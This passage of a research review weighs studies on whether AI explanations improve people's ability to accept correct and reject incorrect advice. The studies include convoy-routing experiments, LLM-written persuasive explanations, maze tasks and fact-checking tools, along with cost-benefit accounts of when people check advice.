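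One group of 20 saw only the suggestion. A second group also saw the reason for it. A third saw both, plus how many hours ago the agent had received the information. In the first experiment, the map showed dangers on the current route only, and all participants knew about the detour was that it was at least as safe as the original route. In the second experiment, the map showed dangers on both routes, and the reasons covered every danger and how heavily the agent had weighed it.

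The rates below are calculated from each group's average number of errors.

| What participants saw | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First experiment** | | | |
| Suggestion only | 54% | 7% | 39 points |
| Suggestion and reason | 19% | 9% | 72 points |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 44% | 6% | 50 points |
| **Second experiment** | | | |
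| Suggestion only | 17% | 31% | 52 points |
| Suggestion and reason | 15% | 32% | 53 points |
| Suggestion, reason and age of information | 25% | 26% | 49 points |

The first experiment fits the prediction closely. Participants who saw reasons accepted far less of the wrong advice than those who saw only the suggestion (p = .001), and rejected barely more of the right advice. Participants who also saw the age of the information accepted more of the wrong advice than those who saw reasons alone (p = .016). Six of the eight people who accepted all six wrong suggestions were in the group that saw no reasons. This is much stronger evidence than a rise in trust would be, because the researchers knew which suggestions were wrong and had predicted the pattern in advance.

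Overload does not convincingly explain the third group's results, though. Showing the age of the information added only a few characters to each message. Participants in that group did not report a higher workload than the others, and they reported less time pressure and frustration than those who saw reasons alone. Eye measurements, which the researchers also used to gauge mental effort, showed no significant difference.

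Wright and colleagues themselves suggest ambiguity as a possible explanation. They told participants what the number of hours meant but not how to use it. A sniper reported six hours ago may have left, or may still be there if nobody has checked since. Participants who didn't know what to make of this may have let the agent decide. If so, one confusing detail caused the trouble, and a longer message with clear details might have done no harm. A fourth group shown an equally long but unambiguous message would have helped to separate the two explanations.

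In the second experiment, there were no significant differences in how often participants accepted wrong advice or rejected right advice. The researchers had expected the longer explanations to strain participants more, but reported workload again did not rise. The effect may have been weak because participants could now compare both routes on the map. Even without an explanation, they accepted only 17% of wrong advice, compared with 54% in the first experiment. The right amount of explanation may therefore depend on what people can already see.

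Seeing both routes also had a drawback, as participants made fewer correct decisions overall. Those who saw the suggestion without reasons followed about 80% of all advice in the first experiment and 51% in the second. In the second, they caught more of the agent's mistakes but also rejected many more of its good suggestions, and their correct decisions fell slightly, from 14.1 to 13.2 out of 18. The fall was larger among participants who saw reasons, from 15.7 to 13.3. That could be a sign of overload from the map and the explanation together, but weighing two routes is also harder than judging one.

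Trust ratings would have been a poor guide to the right amount of explanation. In the first experiment, participants who saw reasons made the fewest errors but trusted the agent least. Their average trust rating was 54.4 on a scale from 12 to 84, compared with 58.6 among those who saw only the suggestion and 61.6 among those who also saw the age of the information. Only the difference from the last group was statistically significant. The group that trusted the agent most accepted 44% of its wrong advice.

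### More detail for doctors

In medicine, more explanation has been associated with more over-reliance. *The Role of Explanations on Trust and Reliance in Clinical Decision Support* (Bussone, Stumpf and O'Sullivan, 2015) compared two versions of a prototype system that suggested diagnoses. One gave a fuller account of the facts behind each suggestion, and the other was more selective. Seven primary care practitioners and a nurse practitioner used the system to diagnose fictional patients with balance disorders. All had general medical training, but none specialised in these disorders.

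Participants who saw the fuller explanations trusted the system more but over-relied on it. Those who saw the selective explanations questioned its reliability and relied too much on their own judgment, rejecting correct suggestions. The system's stated confidence in a diagnosis only slightly affected trust and reliance.

This supports the idea that the amount of explanation matters, but it doesn't show which amount is best. The study compared only two versions, so it couldn't show whether something in between would have worked better. Detail may simply make people more willing to follow advice, so that they reject good advice less often but follow bad advice more often. If the overload account were right, the fuller explanation should have confused these practitioners, but they came away more trusting.

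The study was also exploratory, and with only eight people divided between two versions, one unusually cautious doctor could change the result. Its most useful evidence may be what the participants asked for. They wanted help to interpret the confidence figure, check that the disorder fitted the patient, follow the system's reasoning and compare the suggestion with other possible diagnoses. A longer list of facts would not necessarily provide these particular kinds of information.

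### Studies of trust and understanding

Two other studies often come up in discussions of the right amount of explanation, but neither measured whether people followed correct advice and rejected incorrect advice.

In *How Much Information?*, Kizilcec (2016) tested three levels of explanation in an online course where students graded each other's work and an algorithm helped determine the final grade. The course had 103 students in the study, according to the marketing research service WARC. Students who received a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less, unless it explained how the grading worked. When it gave them too much information, the gain in trust disappeared. The level of explanation did not affect trust among students who got the grade they expected. Kizilcec concluded that designers should aim for "not too little and not too much" transparency.

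The view predicts this pattern, but the result is about trust rather than the use of advice, since the students received a grade and had nothing to accept or reject. Greater trust would be good only if the grades were fair. The result also suggests that the right amount of explanation may depend on the situation as much as on the person, because the explanation mattered only to students whose grades were lower than they expected.

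In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) expected a moderate amount of explanation to work best, but they did not find this. They gave 17 people, none with a background in computer science, up to eight song recommendations each, with explanations on paper. After each song, a researcher asked why they thought the system had chosen it. The researchers then scored how well each person understood the system.

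The researchers varied the explanations' soundness, meaning how truthfully they describe the system, and their completeness, meaning how much of the system they cover. The system combined 100 decision trees, each of which judged songs by features such as loudness and tempo. The most sound explanation described those trees and showed a sample of them. A less sound version replaced them with a single tree, and the least sound with a rule that used just one feature. The researchers made explanations more complete by adding information such as how the system found listeners with similar tastes.

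| Explanation | Understanding | Trust in the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High soundness, high completeness | Three of the four best scores | Highest for most of the group |
| Medium soundness, medium completeness | Mostly among the lowest scores | Between the extremes |
| High soundness, low completeness | Among the lowest scores | Higher than with low soundness |
| Low soundness, high completeness | Second-best average | The three lowest ratings |

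In the study by Kulesza and colleagues, people understood the system best with the fullest explanation, and most of those given the medium one understood it poorly. The researchers had expected the fullest explanation to overwhelm people and the medium one to be the "sweet spot". Oversimplifying caused a different problem, as one participant couldn't see why the explanations always cited loudness and nothing else about the songs. That doubt was justified, because the system didn't really rely on a single feature.

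The results contain one hint of overload. People who saw the soundest explanations spent much of their attention on the details of individual songs and looked less often at the overview of the whole system, so detail can distract people from more useful information. But each group had only four or five people. They also spent up to two hours with a researcher who kept asking them to explain the system, whereas someone choosing music at home would be unlikely to study four decision trees.

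Better understanding might help people recognise bad recommendations, but the study didn't test this. Whether a person should like a song also has no correct answer, so the study could not have measured over-reliance or under-reliance as the convoy experiments did.

### Which details, and for whom

The convoy and music studies both cast doubt on the idea that there is a single quantity to adjust in an explanation. In *Explainable agency*, Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion by studying people's preferences. Their system used logical steps to reach conclusions, such as that a ship was fishing illegally, and then explained them at several levels of detail. Each simplification removed one type of information, such as routine logical steps or background knowledge. The researchers asked 123 online participants and five industry experts to rate explanations about maritime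 patrol and weather prediction.

People generally preferred the more complex explanations, as long as the system left out the low-level logic. They cared whether the causes fitted together. Some rated an explanation lower if it included what they considered common sense, and the experts did not need the background knowledge. Whether a detail helped therefore depended on the person and the scenario. Blom and colleagues conclude that the important question is which types of causal information are relevant to a person in a given context, rather than whether people prefer simple or complex explanations. The study measured satisfaction, so people might still make better decisions with an explanation they liked less.

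Studies of people's decisions provide some evidence that the effect of an explanation depends on the user. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions in educational tutoring, concludes that explanations can improve performance under certain conditions, particularly for novices. In the second convoy experiment, Wright and colleagues used a questionnaire to divide participants into two groups, one more prone to complacency about automation and one less prone. The groups caught about the same number of the agent's mistakes when they saw only its suggestion. When they also saw its reasons, the less prone group caught more, and the gap was widest when the reasons came with the age of the information.

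The same explanation may therefore help a person who tends to question the agent but do little for one who tends to defer to it. This is a reason to be cautious about giving less detail to anyone who seems overloaded, because that person may not be using the explanation at all. But the comparison split groups of 20 roughly in half, and a difference between two sets of about ten people is too uncertain a basis for setting the right amount of explanation for anyone.

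## The view that explanations persuade whether or not the advice is right

Other researchers think that an explanation works mainly as an argument for the advice, and that reading it makes people more willing to accept the advice. Both of the previous views assume instead that people use the explanation to judge the advice. If the forecasting software adds a paragraph about strong autumn sales, the shop manager is more likely to order 1,000 umbrellas. That helps if 1,000 is the right number, but if the new rival has halved demand, the same paragraph makes a costly mistake more likely.

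On this view, explanations make people more likely to follow advice, by about the same amount whether it is right or wrong. Under-reliance falls, over-reliance rises, and discrimination, the ability to tell right advice from wrong, barely changes. If the argument from opacity is correct, discrimination should rise, so researchers can test the two views by reporting results for right and wrong advice separately.

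### Beer, books and logic

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) gave an early statement of the view in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* They had noticed that in earlier studies, people made better decisions when an AI system explained its advice, but the AI alone would have done better still. In one study, people trying to spot deceptive reviews were right 51.1% of the time unaided and 74.6% of the time with an AI that explained itself, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. When an AI is that much better than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their results.

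Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. They recruited more than 1,600 crowd workers, and about 100 in each group completed the task. Some judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive or negative, and others answered logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT). The AI, built on a 2019 language model called RoBERTa, was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions.

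For each task, one group saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while other groups also saw an explanation. For reviews, the explanation was highlighted words or phrases. For logic questions, it was a short argument the researchers wrote for whichever answer the AI had given.

Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On beer reviews, people were right 89% of the time with the confidence figure alone and 88% with highlights added (p = .24). On both beer reviews and logic questions, people who saw explanations did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong, and these effects largely cancelled out. The researchers tested the overall scores for significance, but not the separate results for correct and incorrect advice.

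Book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about one, people who saw its explanation did about 5% better than those who saw only its confidence. Most people could spot the AI's mistakes on this task without help, and everyone learned the correct answer after each review. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed the obvious mistakes and learned to rely on the AI less.

Some groups also saw the case for the AI's second choice. If explanations work as arguments, an argument for the other side should make people agree with the AI less often. It did when the AI's confidence was low, but accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 reviews of each kind on which it was least confident, so people who simply became more doubtful would have lost more right answers than they gained.

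Few participants seem to have used explanations to check the AI. Among those who mentioned using explanations, 17% on the review tasks and 2% on the logic questions said they used them for that purpose. About 30% of those on the review tasks said the highlights helped them read faster.

### Neutral and persuasive explanations

Language models can now write a fluent case for almost any prediction. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether people follow advice more often when the case for it is more persuasive. Some of the 320 participants predicted whether a person in US census data earned more than $108,000 a year in today's money, and the rest predicted whether a secondary-school student would pass a class. After some practice, each participant made 20 predictions and learned the correct answer after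 each one.

The advice came from GPT-4o, which was right on roughly three-quarters of the income cases and two-thirds of the student cases. Each task had four groups of 40 people, one of which saw only the prediction. For the other groups, the researchers prompted GPT-4o to explain its prediction in one of three styles.

| What participants saw | How often they followed advice, compared with prediction alone | Participants more accurate than the AI |
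|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | – | 30.0% |
| Neutral explanation | More often (p = 0.03) | 31.2% |
| Persuasive explanation | More often, but short of significance (p < 0.09) | 22.5% |
| Explanation in the style of propaganda, with logical fallacies | No significant difference | 23.8% |

The styles differed significantly in how often people followed advice (p = 0.03), but not in accuracy (p = 0.44). Even the effect on following advice was small. Style accounted for about 3% of the variation in reliance after controlling for the task, and for less than 1% of the variation in accuracy.

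The researchers then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only the prediction followed it more often when it was right, so they could partly tell right predictions from wrong ones. With explanations, people followed more predictions of both kinds, and the increase for wrong ones was as large as for right ones, or larger in some groups. The persuasion view predicts this result, but the analysis was exploratory, so researchers still need to check the result in an experiment designed for that purpose.

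The unchanged accuracy is weak evidence by itself. Suppose people follow five more pieces of advice in every hundred, whether or not the advice is right. If the AI is right 70% of the time, their accuracy rises by only two percentage points, and an experiment of this size could easily miss that.

The results also fit poorly with the simplest version of the view, in which explanations work as arguments and stronger arguments persuade more people. The neutral explanations had the clearest effect, so giving people any reason may matter more than giving a forceful one. The most extreme explanations may have put people off. One described any doubt that a student would pass as "a baseless attack" on the student's potential. People also took much longer to respond to these explanations, perhaps because they were working out what to make of them.

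Marusich and colleagues later gave the same prompts to two newer models, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and found that the three styles differed in broadly similar ways. They expect similar results from people but did not repeat the experiment with the newer explanations.

### Equally good reasons for right and wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil. Fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered these questions correctly. Participants saw answers from a fictional AI called Theta, which was right half the time. Some answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, some with both and some with neither.

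The explanations came from ChatGPT running GPT-4o in the summer of 2024. The researchers asked it why the correct answer was correct, and then why the wrong answer was correct. It wrote a paragraph supporting each.

| What came with the answer | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
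| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

Discrimination was negative without sources because the researchers had picked questions on which the wrong answer tended to sound more plausible. Explanations increased agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6, so discrimination rose. But Kim and colleagues did not find a significant difference between the two increases, so the larger one for right answers may be due to chance.

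Participants' ratings support the persuasion view more strongly. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well Theta justified its answer at 5.52 when it explained a right answer and 5.51 when it explained a wrong one. Without explanations or sources, the ratings were below 3. Explanations also made people more confident in their final answers, including the wrong ones, and less likely to have a follow-up question. When Theta was wrong and gave no sources, 65.3% of people had one if it gave no explanation, compared with 27.6% if it did.

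Explanations were less persuasive when they contradicted themselves, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People followed 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = .002). However, the contradictions occurred on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

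Sources were the only addition that raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones. The links were real and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened them had a good chance of finding a mistake in the answer. Yet 189 of the 308 participants never clicked one, and some wrote that just having sources made an answer more credible.

### Explanations that people don't read

An explanation may influence people even if they never read it. Ostinelli, Bonezzi and Lisjak (2024), in *Unintended effects of algorithmic transparency*, found that merely believing they can get an explanation of how an algorithm works makes people feel they understand it better. The researchers attribute this to a feeling of empowerment. This false sense of understanding can lead people to rely on the algorithm's recommendations without good reason.

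Suppose the forecasting software has a button marked "How this forecast works". The shop manager never presses it, but knowing it is there makes the software seem less mysterious. The button appears beside good and bad forecasts alike, so any extra trust it creates can't help the manager tell them apart.

According to Ostinelli and colleagues, the strength of this effect depends on what the explanation is about and on whether people think it would help them use the algorithm more effectively. Unlike persuasion by argument, the effect occurs without anyone reading an argument, but both can increase reliance without giving people any information about whether the advice is right.

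### How the answer was produced

Researchers call an explanation plausible if it seems coherent and convincing to people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the system reached its output. An explanation can have one quality without the other. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* notes that a persuasive but unfaithful explanation can give users unjustified confidence and hide the system's weaknesses.

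The gap is easiest to see when a person asks a language model to explain an answer it has already given. Sarkar (2024) explains in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* that the model then generates new text, one word or word fragment at a time, that fits the request and the conversation so far. It does not use a record of the calculations behind the first answer. Sarkar calls the new text an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it appears to describe.

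Sarkar concludes that an explanation written after the answer cannot truly report how the model reached that answer. This may be too strong, because a model that continues a conversation processes its earlier answer again and may recover some information about how it was formed. But the explanation may not use this information accurately. Sarkar's argument also applies less directly to a reasoning trace, because the trace comes before the answer and can influence it.

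Many users don't make this distinction. Before their main experiment, Kim and colleagues watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT. Nine thought that, at least in some cases, its explanations described reasonably faithfully how it had reached the answer. Three participants who knew a lot about language models firmly rejected the idea.

An unfaithful explanation makes it harder to find flaws in the system's method. If the umbrella forecast is a ten-year average but the explanation describes an analysis of local competition, the manager will wrongly assume that the forecast accounts for the rival.

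A convincing explanation is useful evidence for an answer only if the system produces convincing explanations more often when it is right. In terms of odds:

odds after reading = odds before reading × (share of right answers with a convincing explanation / share of wrong answers with one)

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, so the odds that any answer is right are 4 to 1. If it explains 90% of its answers convincingly, whether they are right or wrong, a convincing explanation leaves the odds at 4 to 1, and a reader who becomes more confident because of it is making a mistake. If it explains 90% of its right answers convincingly but only 45% of its wrong ones, a convincing explanation raises the odds to 8 to 1. An unconvincing one lowers the chance that the answer is right to about 42%, so on a yes-or-no question the reader should reject the AI's answer, because the other one is more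 likely to be right.

The nearly identical ratings for Theta's explanations suggest a ratio close to 1, at least for people who knew little about the questions. A person who noticed the figures for Brazil could do better. The explanation may have had nothing to do with how ChatGPT would normally answer the question, but it still contained claims that a reader could test.

Making explanations more faithful to the model would not necessarily stop them from persuading people. For some of the beer-review groups, Bansal and colleagues chose the highlighted words with LIME, which estimates how much each part of the input influenced a model's output. Those highlights were based on the model's behaviour, but people who saw them still did worse when the AI was wrong.

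### Logic questions with a newer model

The strongest evidence in this report against this view comes from Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*. They gave 80 university students ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers, six of them right and four wrong. Twenty students saw only the answers, and another 20 also saw the model's explanations.

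| What students saw | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and ChatGPT-5's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Students who saw explanations corrected more wrong answers than those who didn't, but they would have corrected fewer if explanations only persuaded people. They were also more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. One likely reason is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. To check an explanation, Theta's users would have had to know the facts already or look them up.

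The study is small. Each group had 20 students, who each faced four wrong answers. Students with explanations corrected 38 of their group's 80 wrong answers, compared with 22 for students without explanations. All 80 involved the same four questions, so clumsy explanations on one or two could account for much of the gain. The paper also reports identical test results for corrections and accuracy, which looks like a copying error. The evidence for the improvement in accuracy is stronger, because a separate comparison between the groups supports it.

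The same researchers found no such benefit on visual puzzles, in which people work out the missing picture in a pattern. In one experiment, 27 students answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, then saw an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer, and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence rose only after they saw the explanation.

### When more acceptance helps

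Defenders of explanations reasonably reply that when the AI is usually right, following it more often tends to improve people's decisions, as it did for the invented user in the first section.

Whether this works depends on how accurate the AI is. With explanations, the invented user followed 95% of right advice instead of 80%, and 80% of wrong advice instead of 60%. If the AI is right on a share *a* of 100 yes-or-no questions, the change in the number of correct decisions is:

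15 × *a* × 100 / 100 − 20 × (1 − *a*) × 100 / 100 = 35*a* − 20

In the example, the AI was right 80% of the time and the user gained eight correct decisions. With an AI that was right about 57% of the time, the user would gain nothing from the explanations, and at 50% the user would make 2.5 fewer correct decisions. The reply therefore holds for a reliable AI, but it can fail if the AI becomes less accurate, for example because the shop's old sales figures no longer reflect demand.

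Accepting more advice also limits how much a person can improve on the AI's decisions. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* points out that people's accuracy approaches the AI's own as they follow more of its advice. Without explanations, the invented user rejected 24 pieces of advice. If those had included all 20 of the AI's mistakes, the user would have got 96 questions right. With explanations, the user rejected only eight, so even if all eight had been mistakes, the user would have got 88 right.

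If accuracy were all that mattered, an organisation with an AI much better than its staff might do best to let the AI decide alone. But organisations often keep a person involved to catch the AI's mistakes, and an explanation that makes people more likely to follow the AI's advice undermines that purpose.

The reply also treats all mistakes as equally bad. With explanations, the invented user's accuracy score rose from 72 to 80. The user rejected 12 fewer pieces of right advice but followed four more pieces of wrong advice. That is an improvement only if following a piece of wrong advice does less than three times as much harm as rejecting a piece of right advice. If the advice had been to dismiss 100 reports of child abuse, the explanations would have prevented 12 needless investigations, but four more children who needed help would have gone without it.

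Such harm is harder to see in average accuracy when the AI is very accurate. If the AI is right 99% of the time, people who go from accepting 60% of its mistakes to accepting all of them lose only 0.4 percentage points of accuracy. That is 40 more uncaught mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and the accuracy score doesn't measure how serious they are.

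## The view that explanations help only when they make checking easier

ChatGPT-5's reasoning on logic questions was much easier to check than Theta's claims about Brazil. Some researchers think that whether an explanation works depends on how easy it is to check. They think people check advice when they expect the benefit to outweigh the effort, so an explanation reduces over-reliance only if checking with it takes less effort than doing the task alone.

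Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, which first appeared as a preprint in 2022, took the idea from behavioural economics. They doubt that over-reliance is an unavoidable flaw in human thinking. People rarely send an automatic reply to an important email from their boss, for example, so they can be careful when it matters. The paper sets out the account in words, but a simple inequality captures it. A person checks a piece of advice if

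p × q × B > C

Here p is the person's estimate of the chance that the advice is wrong, and q is the chance that a check would reveal the mistake and lead to the right answer. B is what the person gains by being right instead of wrong, and C is the effort of checking.

Suppose the shop manager thinks there is a 10% chance that the forecast of 1,000 umbrellas is badly wrong, which would cost the shop £500. A check would catch the mistake four times in five, so it is worth 0.1 × 0.8 × £500 = £40. Without an explanation, the manager would have to redo the forecast to check it, which takes an afternoon worth £60, so they place the order unchecked. If a one-line explanation states that 1,000 is the ten-year average, the manager can read it in a minute and notice that the average doesn't account for the new rival. A forty-page printout would take longer to read than the forecast takes to redo, so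 the manager would still place the order unchecked.

If a check is equally likely to succeed either way, the explanation changes what the manager does only when

effort of checking with the explanation < p × q × B < effort of doing the task alone

If £5,000 were at stake, the manager would redo the forecast even without an explanation, so having one would only save time. Even a one-minute check might not be worth the trouble for £10.

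The inequality also covers persuasion. An explanation that makes the advice look sound lowers p, which gives people less reason to check, even if the explanation also makes checking easier.

### Finding the way out of a maze

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this view in five studies with 731 online workers. Participants had to find which of a maze's four possible exits the path from the start led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone were in pilot tests (83.5%). Easy mazes had 10 × 10 squares, medium ones 25 × 25 and hard ones 50 × 50.

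Some participants saw only the suggestion. Others also saw the AI's path in one of four forms:

- Highlighted: a line on the maze traced the whole path.
- Written: a list beside the maze gave each move, such as "left, up, right, up".
- Incomplete: the line stopped if the path crossed a wall.
- Salient: the line turned blue after the path crossed a wall.

Whenever the AI was wrong, its path went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the mistake.

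The first study compared 170 people who saw only the suggestion with 170 who saw highlights. Half of each group solved easy and medium mazes, and half solved hard ones. The second study added 170 people who saw written directions. In the fourth study, 114 people solved hard mazes, earning 1 cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other.

The table shows the estimated differences in over-reliance, apparently in log-odds. A positive figure means people accepted more wrong suggestions in the first condition named.

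| Mazes | Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Suggestion only vs highlights | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Medium | Suggestion only vs highlights | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Hard | Suggestion only vs highlights | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Medium | Written directions vs highlights | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Hard | Written directions vs highlights | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| Hard | 1-cent vs 50-cent reward | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

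Highlights clearly reduced over-reliance only on hard mazes. The estimate of 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong exit were about 5.7 times as high without them. If people accepted half of the wrong suggestions without highlights, they would accept about 15% with them. On easy mazes, people could find the exit about as quickly as they could trace the highlighted line, so the line saved them little time.

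Written directions described the same path as the highlights but did not reduce over-reliance at any level of difficulty. Readers had to turn each word into a move on the maze, which may have taken as much effort as solving the maze themselves. The directions did not increase over-reliance either, which counts against the idea that any explanation makes people more trusting.

The third study tested how far over-reliance could fall. It gave hard mazes to 16 people who saw the incomplete line and 15 who saw the salient one, which turned blue, and compared them with the earlier groups. Nobody in the salient group accepted a wrong exit. Fifteen people are too few to show that the true rate is zero, but people apparently don't follow advice they can see is wrong.

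The larger reward also reduced over-reliance, as expected if people weigh effort against gain. In the fifth study, 76 people chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with the suggestion alone and a smaller payment for solving one with an explanation as well. The researchers adjusted the smaller payment to measure how much people would give up for the explanation. On medium mazes, people gave up 18.6 more credits for highlights than for written directions. The difference was worth slightly less than two cents, but it shows that people preferred the highlights, which were easier to check.

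Mazes suit this account unusually well, because a proposed route is much easier to check than to find. The highlights also showed the AI's exact path, so a user could follow it and see where it crossed a wall. Many real explanations show only which parts of the input mattered most, and a user can't find a mistake in those the same way. The studies don't report how often people rejected correct suggestions (under-reliance), but highlights probably didn't make this much more common, since accuracy on hard mazes rose with them.

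Before the maze studies, the researchers started two experiments in which people answered questions about Wikipedia passages of one or five paragraphs. They stopped both early because no large effect appeared. They suspect that five paragraphs weren't hard enough, since many participants said they had skimmed or searched the text. That is plausible, but whenever an explanation doesn't help, defenders of this view can say that it didn't save enough effort, which makes the view hard to disprove.

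Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that explanations didn't help people answer Law School Admission Test questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues because the arguments were too hard to follow. ChatGPT-5's explanations later did help students with questions from the same test. Both results fit this view if ChatGPT-5's explanations were easier to check, but nobody measured whether they were. A stricter test would measure how long people take to do the task alone and how long they take to check the explanation, then use the difference to predict whether the explanation will help.

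### Evidence one click away

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations from a language model on a more realistic task. In the study, 208 online workers judged a fact-checking system built on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized open model from 2024. They saw the system's verdicts on eight claims, one of which was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it took to build. Each verdict came with a level of certainty, and participants could click to open the two documents it was based on. They then chose whether to use the verdict or do more research. Half of the verdicts were wrong.

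One group saw no further explanation, a second saw a written explanation of the verdict, and a third saw an explanation of why the system was more or less certain.

| Explanation | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Discrimination | Opened both documents for every claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.8% | 35.5% | 37.3 points | 83% |
| Of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 36.6 points | 57% |
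| Of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 39.3 points | 55% |

The explanations had no significant effect on how often people followed the advice (p = .164), whether it was right or wrong. However, many participants seem to have read the explanation instead of a document, and they judged the advice about equally well. The account predicts this if the explanations were useful summaries. But people who saw the verdict explained also followed slightly more of both the right and the wrong advice, as the persuasion view predicts, although that difference could be due to chance.

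All three groups were much better at telling right advice from wrong than Theta's users, whose discrimination never exceeded about five points. Easy access to evidence is a likely reason. Warren and colleagues put the documents on the same screen as the verdict, so checking took one click and a short read. All but three of the 208 participants opened at least one document, whereas most of Theta's users never clicked a link.

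The experiment can't show how much the documents helped, because every group had them. Participants could also choose "do more research" without deciding that the verdict was wrong, which makes caution easier than in a test where they have to commit to an answer. The documents were also short, and Warren and colleagues warn that people may be less able to spot evidence taken out of context in longer or more complex ones.

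Trial runs of the study also suggest that people may not need the AI's advice when reading the evidence is enough to settle the question. When the researchers asked whether each claim was true, several people concentrated on the documents and paid little attention to the AI. The researchers changed the question and added a five-minute limit to make participants consider the AI's output.

People who trusted the system more used the documents less (r = −.29) and its explanations more (r = .26). That fits the inequality, since someone who thinks the advice is probably right has less to gain from checking it. People may also have lost trust because they found mistakes when they read the documents.

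### Doubts that don't change the draft

Making evidence easier to find may not be enough if acting on it still takes work. In *PaperTrail*, Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built a tool that splits a language model's answer into claims and matches each one to claims and evidence in the source papers. It marks unsupported claims and lists relevant points the answer left out. The comparison interface had ordinary citations that opened the matching source passage.

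The participants were 26 scientists and engineers at NASA. Each used both interfaces to improve drafts of about 300 words that Google's Gemini model had written about four papers on missions to Mars. One draft compared the papers, and the other defended one of them against likely criticism.

| | Source citations | PaperTrail | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | .015 |
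| Reliance (1 = draft left unchanged) | 0.73 | 0.75 | .313 |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | .026 |

PaperTrail made people trust the model less, but they did not edit its drafts significantly more. More than half of the participants mentioned a lack of time. The researchers had suggested about 20 minutes per task, and the system was slow. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the display cluttered on a laptop screen.

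The cost-benefit account can explain this. PaperTrail made people more suspicious of the draft, which raised p, but a suspicious reader still had to read the evidence and rewrite the text. In the mazes, a person who saw the line cross a wall could reject the suggestion with a click, even if they then had to guess the right exit. For written work, C has to include the effort of both finding and correcting a mistake.

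We can learn little about misuse from this result, though, because Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by how many words people changed and did not score whether the changes were improvements. Leaving a correct sentence alone counted as reliance just as leaving a false one did. The researchers also excluded 12 of the 38 people who finished, some because they had rushed through without using the tools. Checking may have been least worthwhile for those who rushed, particularly since nobody was paid to take part.

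### Evidence for and against each option

In both studies, the system gave an answer and then supported it, as is usual. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that the system drop the recommendation and instead give evidence for and against whichever option the person is considering. Miller calls this evaluative AI and compares it to a friend called Prudence, who asks what you plan to do and points out the strengths and weaknesses, whereas the usual system is like Bluster, a friend who announces the answer and then defends it.

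Miller's example is a doctor diagnosing a skin lesion. The system narrows seven possible conditions to three, and the doctor chooses which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the system might list the lesion's colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for the diagnosis, and its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. An ordinary explanation would usually give only the evidence for the recommended diagnosis. Miller cites research on trainee anaesthetists in which those who made the best decisions quickly settled on a diagnosis and then looked for evidence against it.

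The proposal does more to make checking hard to skip than to make it easier. Because the system gives no recommendation, people can't get an answer from it without considering the evidence. Designs that force people to think before they see the advice also make the advice take more effort to accept, but Miller objects that they still end with an explanation that supports only one answer.

Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that the approach is unlikely to reduce mental effort. The approach is meant for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, likewise warns that decision-makers may prefer the ease of a simple recommendation.

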